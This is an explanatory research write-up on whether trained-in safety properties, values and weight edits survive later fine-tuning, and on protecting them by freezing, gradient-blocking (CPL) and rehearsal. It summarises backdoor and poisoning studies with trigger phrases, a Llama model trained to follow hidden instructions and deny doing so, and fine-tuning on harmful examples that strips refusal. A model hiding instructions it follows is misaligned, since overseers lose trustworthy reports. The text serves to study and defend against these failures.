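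Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both scored about the same on tests of misalignment, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. Later training therefore changed these properties little overall, though we can't tell whether it rewarded them or left them unrewarded. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that agents trained to avoid harmful actions remained safer after further training for helpfulness alone. This is a harder test because safety and helpfulness traded off in these experiments.

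### Parts of a value that later training never uses

A value affects many behaviors, and later training usually exercises only some of them. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that followed five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had seen the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

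They also tried the idea with "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules. During fine-tuning on code that demonstrated four of the rules, the models followed the other four less and less. Few experiments have measured a trained-in disposition weakening while later training leaves it out. But the disposition may have been penalized rather than merely unrewarded. Code that repeatedly omits a rule where it could apply is evidence against the rule, so the loss would penalize following it.

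*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tried something similar with models trained on a written constitution from the start of pretraining. When fine-tuned without any of the examples that cited a particular article, the models still cited it 21% as often as they did when fine-tuned on all the examples.

Training that opposes one part of a value can damage the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL to reinforce traits such as honesty and caution. They then fine-tuned both the resulting model and a version from before the RL to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

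| Test | Before RL | After RL on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The RL made little difference on the main health test, where the fine-tuning directly penalized good answers, but a large difference on behaviour that the medical data didn't cover. The comparison model had no RL, so the extra resistance may come from extensive RL in general rather than from the traits it rewarded, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

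### How far other evidence carries over

Edited facts are probably a poor guide to values a model has learned from many documents. Such values may be spread widely through the network, like the original facts that held up well under fine-tuning. Edited facts may be a better guide when an engineer changes a goal by altering a few thousand weights, as in the Craftax agent.

When a change was made may matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues as finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviours from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours from pretraining are far more robust. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the same study's idea of "alignment elasticity", the tendency of models to revert to what they learned in pretraining. If this holds for goals, an edit made late in training would be less stable than the goal it replaced.

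Refusal may also be more fragile than other values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training on chemistry material weakened both the models' values and their refusals. Models exposed early to the constitution kept their lead on values, but the exposure did not clearly protect their refusals. These models also kept their lead on values after the researchers removed the direction in the models' activity that produces refusals. The researchers conclude that values are more deeply embedded than refusals.

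Part of this difference could come from the tests. The researchers measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, whereas for most attacks on refusal they counted a single harmful answer in five attempts as a failure. Chemistry training had also left the models unable to answer the questions about moral dilemmas with a single letter, so the researchers had to start the answers for them.

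A goal also differs from a fact in how often a network uses it. The Space Needle's location matters only when a text mentions the tower, but an agent's goal may influence every action. Training can then reinforce the goal more often if the actions it leads to score well, and can more often alter the weights that the goal shares with the agent's skills.

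## Testing what eroded a change, and making one last

When a change has disappeared during further training, an engineer can look for the cause by repeating the training with one force switched off at a time. The experiment uses several copies of the altered network, which differ in three settings:

- weight decay on or off for the altered weights
- the altered weights frozen or free to move
- training data with or without the examples that call on the changed behaviour

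Testing every combination takes eight runs. Each run also needs an unedited copy trained on the same batches, and repeating everything with the data in three different orders brings the total to 48. Calculating the decay beforehand often halves this. If λ times the sum of the learning rates is below about 0.01, decay can't remove more than about 1% of the change, so the runs without decay aren't worth doing.

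The decay setting should apply only to the altered weights. Without decay, the network's other weights would grow, which would lower their effective learning rate and so change the interference as well.

Wen and Zhang filtered the data by removing every text that contained a content word from an edit's prompt or its true answer. For the fact about Windows Mobile, the words included "window", "mobile" and "develop". An engineer should replace the removed examples with others to keep the number of steps the same. A word filter misses indirect opposition, such as cheerful answers that push a model away from refusing, so it helps to measure the opposing alignment c too.

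### What to measure

During each run, the engineer tracks the component along the change, how often the network shows the changed behaviour, and what it does otherwise. The component is measured against the unedited copy and starts at 1.

In the running example, weight decay should bring the component down to 0.74 after 10,000 steps. Without decay, it should stay at 1.00, give or take 0.03 for random drift. If the component matches these figures but the behaviour has vanished in both runs, decay can't be the explanation. Either other weights have learned to cancel the change because it raises the loss on the training data, or interference has disrupted it. Removing the related examples helps distinguish these cases.

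| Cause | What preserves the behaviour | Component along the change | What replaces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss opposes the change | Removing the related examples | Usually falls, at a similar rate in every run | Whatever those examples reward |
| Weight decay | Turning off decay, or freezing the altered weights | Shrinks as e^(−ηλT) | A weaker version of the same behaviour |
| Random drift | Freezing the altered weights | Wanders up in some runs and down in others | Something different in each run |
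| Interference | Freezing, but only partly | Unpredictable, and may hardly move | Often something related |

Random drift and interference are the hardest pair to separate, but training with the examples in several different orders can help. Drift comes from the order of the examples, so it should largely average out across these runs. Interference should do similar damage in every run because it comes from the examples' content, and that damage should change when the engineer substitutes a different unrelated dataset.

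The edits that Wen and Zhang followed fit the interference pattern, because "Apple" changed to "Intel" rather than reverting to "Microsoft". More than one cause can act at once, but the table describes each acting alone.

If the altered weights are frozen, their component stays at 1, so only behaviour is informative in those runs. Behaviour should be tested directly, because fixed probes become less accurate as the model changes and a model can describe itself wrongly. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow hidden instructions and deny doing so. After training meant to make it honest, it admitted to following them 59% of the time, up from under 1%. But it followed them only 8% of the time, down from 81%, so most of its confessions were false.

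### What to hold constant

The learning rate and the number of steps should be the same in every copy, since decay, drift and opposition all depend on them. Interference depends more on how much the network has learned. Stopping each run at the same result, as Wen and Zhang did, controls for this, but networks with frozen layers then train for longer and undergo more decay. Saving the weights at regular intervals lets an engineer compare the copies both at the same step and at the same result.

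A larger change takes longer to reverse and is easier to distinguish from drift. A good control is a random change of the same norm in the same weights. Weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction, so if the tested change consistently shrinks faster than the control across runs, something else in training is reducing it specifically.

The optimizer's state is a less obvious confound. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that Adam's running average of past gradients can carry an influence that doesn't yet show in the model's outputs, and later updates on other data can release it. An engineer should either reset these averages in every copy of the model or start every copy with the same ones.

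Two baselines are worth including. One is knowledge that was never edited, such as the original facts that survived in Wen and Zhang's experiment while the edits disappeared. The other is a training run on ordinary data unrelated to the suspected cause. When Basani, Tan and Li replaced honesty training with 500 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate at which the model followed hidden instructions still fell from 82% to 8%, so they could not attribute the drop specifically to honesty training. Other researchers have removed many trained-in behaviours just by teaching models to talk like pirates.

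### One behaviour under both kinds of training

The best-matched comparison is probably the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues. In that experiment, a motive survived neutral fine-tuning but weakened sharply when 2% of the examples opposed it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tracked an unrewarded change for longer. They used versions of Pythia 6.9B that had learned to switch from English to German after a particular phrase, and continued their ordinary pretraining for at least 1,700 steps on text without that phrase. The behaviour faded slowly. All the versions had switched almost every time at the start, but how fast they stopped depended on how they had learned the behaviour. One version lost it faster than another at first but showed it more often after 3,000 steps.

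In a separate run, the decline was approximately logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of steps removing about the same number of percentage points. Weight decay alone would remove the same fraction of the change at each step, so something else was probably involved.

For the other kind of training, the researchers fine-tuned the model for 250 steps on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the behaviour almost to zero. By comparison, 1,700 steps of pretraining at 1,024 passages per step is about 1.7 million passages. This large difference isn't a clean measurement of opposition, because the two stages used different batch sizes and optimizer settings, and the fine-tuning opposed answering in German generally rather than the response to the phrase.

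Souly and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with fewer differences in the settings. They first taught it the same kind of behaviour, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers using the same hyperparameters. One hundred examples cut the behaviour to below 30%, but not to zero.

Unrelated training can also remove a change almost completely if it goes on long enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, a different behaviour tied to a phrase fell to nearly zero after fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps, although a caption in the paper gives 32,000.

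Erosion can be much faster, as in the collapse that Basani, Tan and Li saw after 500 examples. The behaviour faded even when the later training didn't simply overwrite the small LoRA matrices through which the model had learned it. When they merged the change into the main weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama and trained a new set of matrices, the rate still fell from 29% to 5%. A false belief about an Olympic gold medal, trained into a different model, was more durable, with its rate falling from 77% to 29% after ordinary instruction data.

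The range is probably due in part to how much the new data differs from the old. Souly and colleagues kept training their Pythia model on the kind of text it already predicted well, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches a new style of answer and so changes more of what the behaviour depends on. Nobody has tested this explanation using the same behaviour and settings.

How the model acquired the change also matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* compares two versions of Qwen3 32B that had learned to avoid some kinds of misconduct. One had learned only from example answers, and the other had first trained on documents about the principles behind those answers. Both then trained on generic questions with answers that the base model had written. At the worst point, the first had lost 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. There was only one run of each.

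### Protecting an unrewarded change

Freezing the altered weights protects them completely from decay, drift and overwriting. Setting their gradients to zero isn't enough, because AdamW applies decay separately and Adam's momentum can keep moving a weight after its gradient becomes zero. Restoring their altered values after every step prevents both, and also works for individual weights within a larger matrix.

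Other layers can still interfere with the change, and freezing them too leaves the network less room to learn. Wen and Zhang note that this slows training and becomes impossible once edits occupy every layer.

Exempting the altered weights from weight decay takes fewer resources. It helps in a long training run but makes almost no difference in a short one, and it does not counter the other forces that erode the change.

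Lowering the learning rate protects a change mostly by reducing the amount of training. Halving it for the same number of steps roughly halves decay, drift and interference, but also progress on the new task. If the engineer doubles the number of steps to make up for it, the product of learning rate and steps is the same as before, and so is the loss to decay or to any steady push. Only drift improves, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the running example, it would fall from 0.030 to 0.021 per weight.

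Other methods allow the weights to move but restrict how. Some remove from each update any part that lies along directions important to the old behaviour. If the engineer computes those directions only once, they can become outdated as the network changes. Yang and colleagues tested several such methods and their own, Collaborative Parameter Learning (CPL), which blocks updates to individual weights.

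CPL compares two gradients, one for the examples the model should remember and one for the new examples. It updates a weight only if both gradients have the same sign for that weight. Suppose the slopes for two weights are 2 and −1 on the remembered examples, and −1 and −3 on the new ones. Raising either weight would lower the loss on the new examples, but raising the first would increase the loss on the remembered examples, so CPL raises only the second. For very small steps, this guarantees that the loss on the remembered examples doesn't rise.

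The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B on medical questions. The model already knew 568 of the answers and had 704 to learn.

| Method | New answers learned | Old answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.1% | 46.5% |
| EWC (penalizes moving weights that matter for the old answers) | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| GPM (avoids directions the old examples use) | 27.0% | 45.2% |
| A-GEM (removes the part of the gradient that conflicts with old examples) | 22.0% | 0.2% |
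| CPL | 27.4% | 0.0% |

CPL seems to offer an excellent tradeoff here, though it had access to every answer the model was supposed to remember. When Yang and colleagues provided only some of those answers, CPL reduced forgetting by 59% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That is still a large benefit, and larger than they got from mixing the same examples into the training data. CPL also takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires a second gradient.

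To preserve an internal change, CPL needs examples that elicit the changed behaviour. It uses them only to decide which updates to block, so the new data still neither reward nor penalize the change. Any weight decay that the optimizer applies separately must also be blocked.

### Why protection fails when the loss opposes the change

If the data penalize a change, the network can usually reduce the loss without touching the altered weights. In the toy network with b₂ set to 3, raising w₁ from 1 to 1.2 moves the output from the correct value of 0 to −0.4. If an engineer then freezes w₁ at 1.2 and trains the other three weights with η = 0.05, the output comes within 0.01 of zero in under ten steps. The edit is still in w₁, but the other weights now offset its effect on the output.

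*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in language models. The researchers took six models that refused more than 90% of harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful examples, which penalize refusal directly. Refusal fell to nearly zero. They had identified the depth at which restoring the original model's activity brought refusal back, so they repeated the fine-tuning with every layer up to that depth frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, this froze 18 of the 32 layers, but the model still refused no more than 1% of harmful requests, about the same as when they froze 18 layers elsewhere.

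The damage had moved to later layers. In the unrestricted Llama model, restoring the original activity at layer 15 was enough to recover refusal, but after the freeze, it had to be restored at layer 27 or 28. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports a similar failure with individual neurons. Freezing the neurons most important for safety protected refusal only when the fine-tuning set had ten examples and more than half of those neurons were frozen. The paper suggests that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen neurons.

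Freezing can work if training pushes only weakly against the change or the rest of the network can't compensate. In Lee and colleagues' Llama model, refusal held up against ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of the time. At 15%, it refused 8% to 14% of the time. When the researchers left only the last one or two layers trainable, two of the six models kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals, and the other four kept almost none. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against a few bad examples that enter a dataset by accident.

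The other measures have the same weakness. Exempting the weights from decay doesn't change the loss gradient, and a lower learning rate only delays the reversal. In the running example with c = 0.01, halving η extends the reversal from about 3,300 steps to about 6,600. If updates are blocked in certain directions, the network can still compensate in others.

CPL, which blocks updates weight by weight, comes closest to an exception because it checks every weight. But suppose a model is edited to answer that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained on new data in which the answer is Microsoft. The edit raises Apple's score and lowers Microsoft's, and training on the new data does the reverse, so CPL would block most of the updates that could teach the model the new answer. The edit would survive because the model had failed to learn from the new data.

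### Rehearsal

The remaining option is to make the loss reward the change through rehearsal, which means mixing in examples on which the changed behaviour is correct. Losing the behaviour then raises the loss, so the gradient pushes the network back toward it and repairs damage from decay, drift and interference. This is why a small share of safety examples preserved refusal through the chemistry training in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

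The rehearsal has to happen alongside the other training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, mixing generic questions with the examples of good behaviour from the start preserved both the behaviour and the model's scores on hard science questions. When the researchers added the generic questions only afterwards, the scores recovered but the behaviour eroded.

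Rehearsal can also preserve a penalized change, though usually only in part. If the same question appears with one answer in three quarters of the examples and another in the rest, the loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 75%. The mix of examples therefore determines how often the behaviour appears, and an engineer who wants more of it needs more rehearsal examples or fewer examples that train against it.

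*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests this with small networks that had learned from people to avoid certain actions. Later training rewarded only completing the task. Networks that didn't rehearse their earlier experience ended up taking the forbidden actions at least 99.9% of the time. Those that rehearsed all of it took them 12% of the time, close to the 13% the researchers predicted from the networks' accumulated experience. A second kind of network, trained with a different learning rule, took them less than 0.1% of the time under full rehearsal, so the result depends on more than the mix of examples.

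Rehearsal protects only the behaviour shown in the examples, not the original weights. The network may gradually come to produce that behaviour in another way, so the component along the change can fall to zero while the behaviour remains perfect. This doesn't matter if the goal is to keep a fact corrected, but it does if an engineer wants to preserve a particular mechanism.

If the edit changed the agent's goal, as with the preference for blue keys, rehearsal on levels with both keys in the same corridor can't maintain it, because those levels reward either colour equally. The engineer would have to add levels that separate the keys and reward taking the blue one. The preference would then last, but only because getting the blue key had become part of the task.
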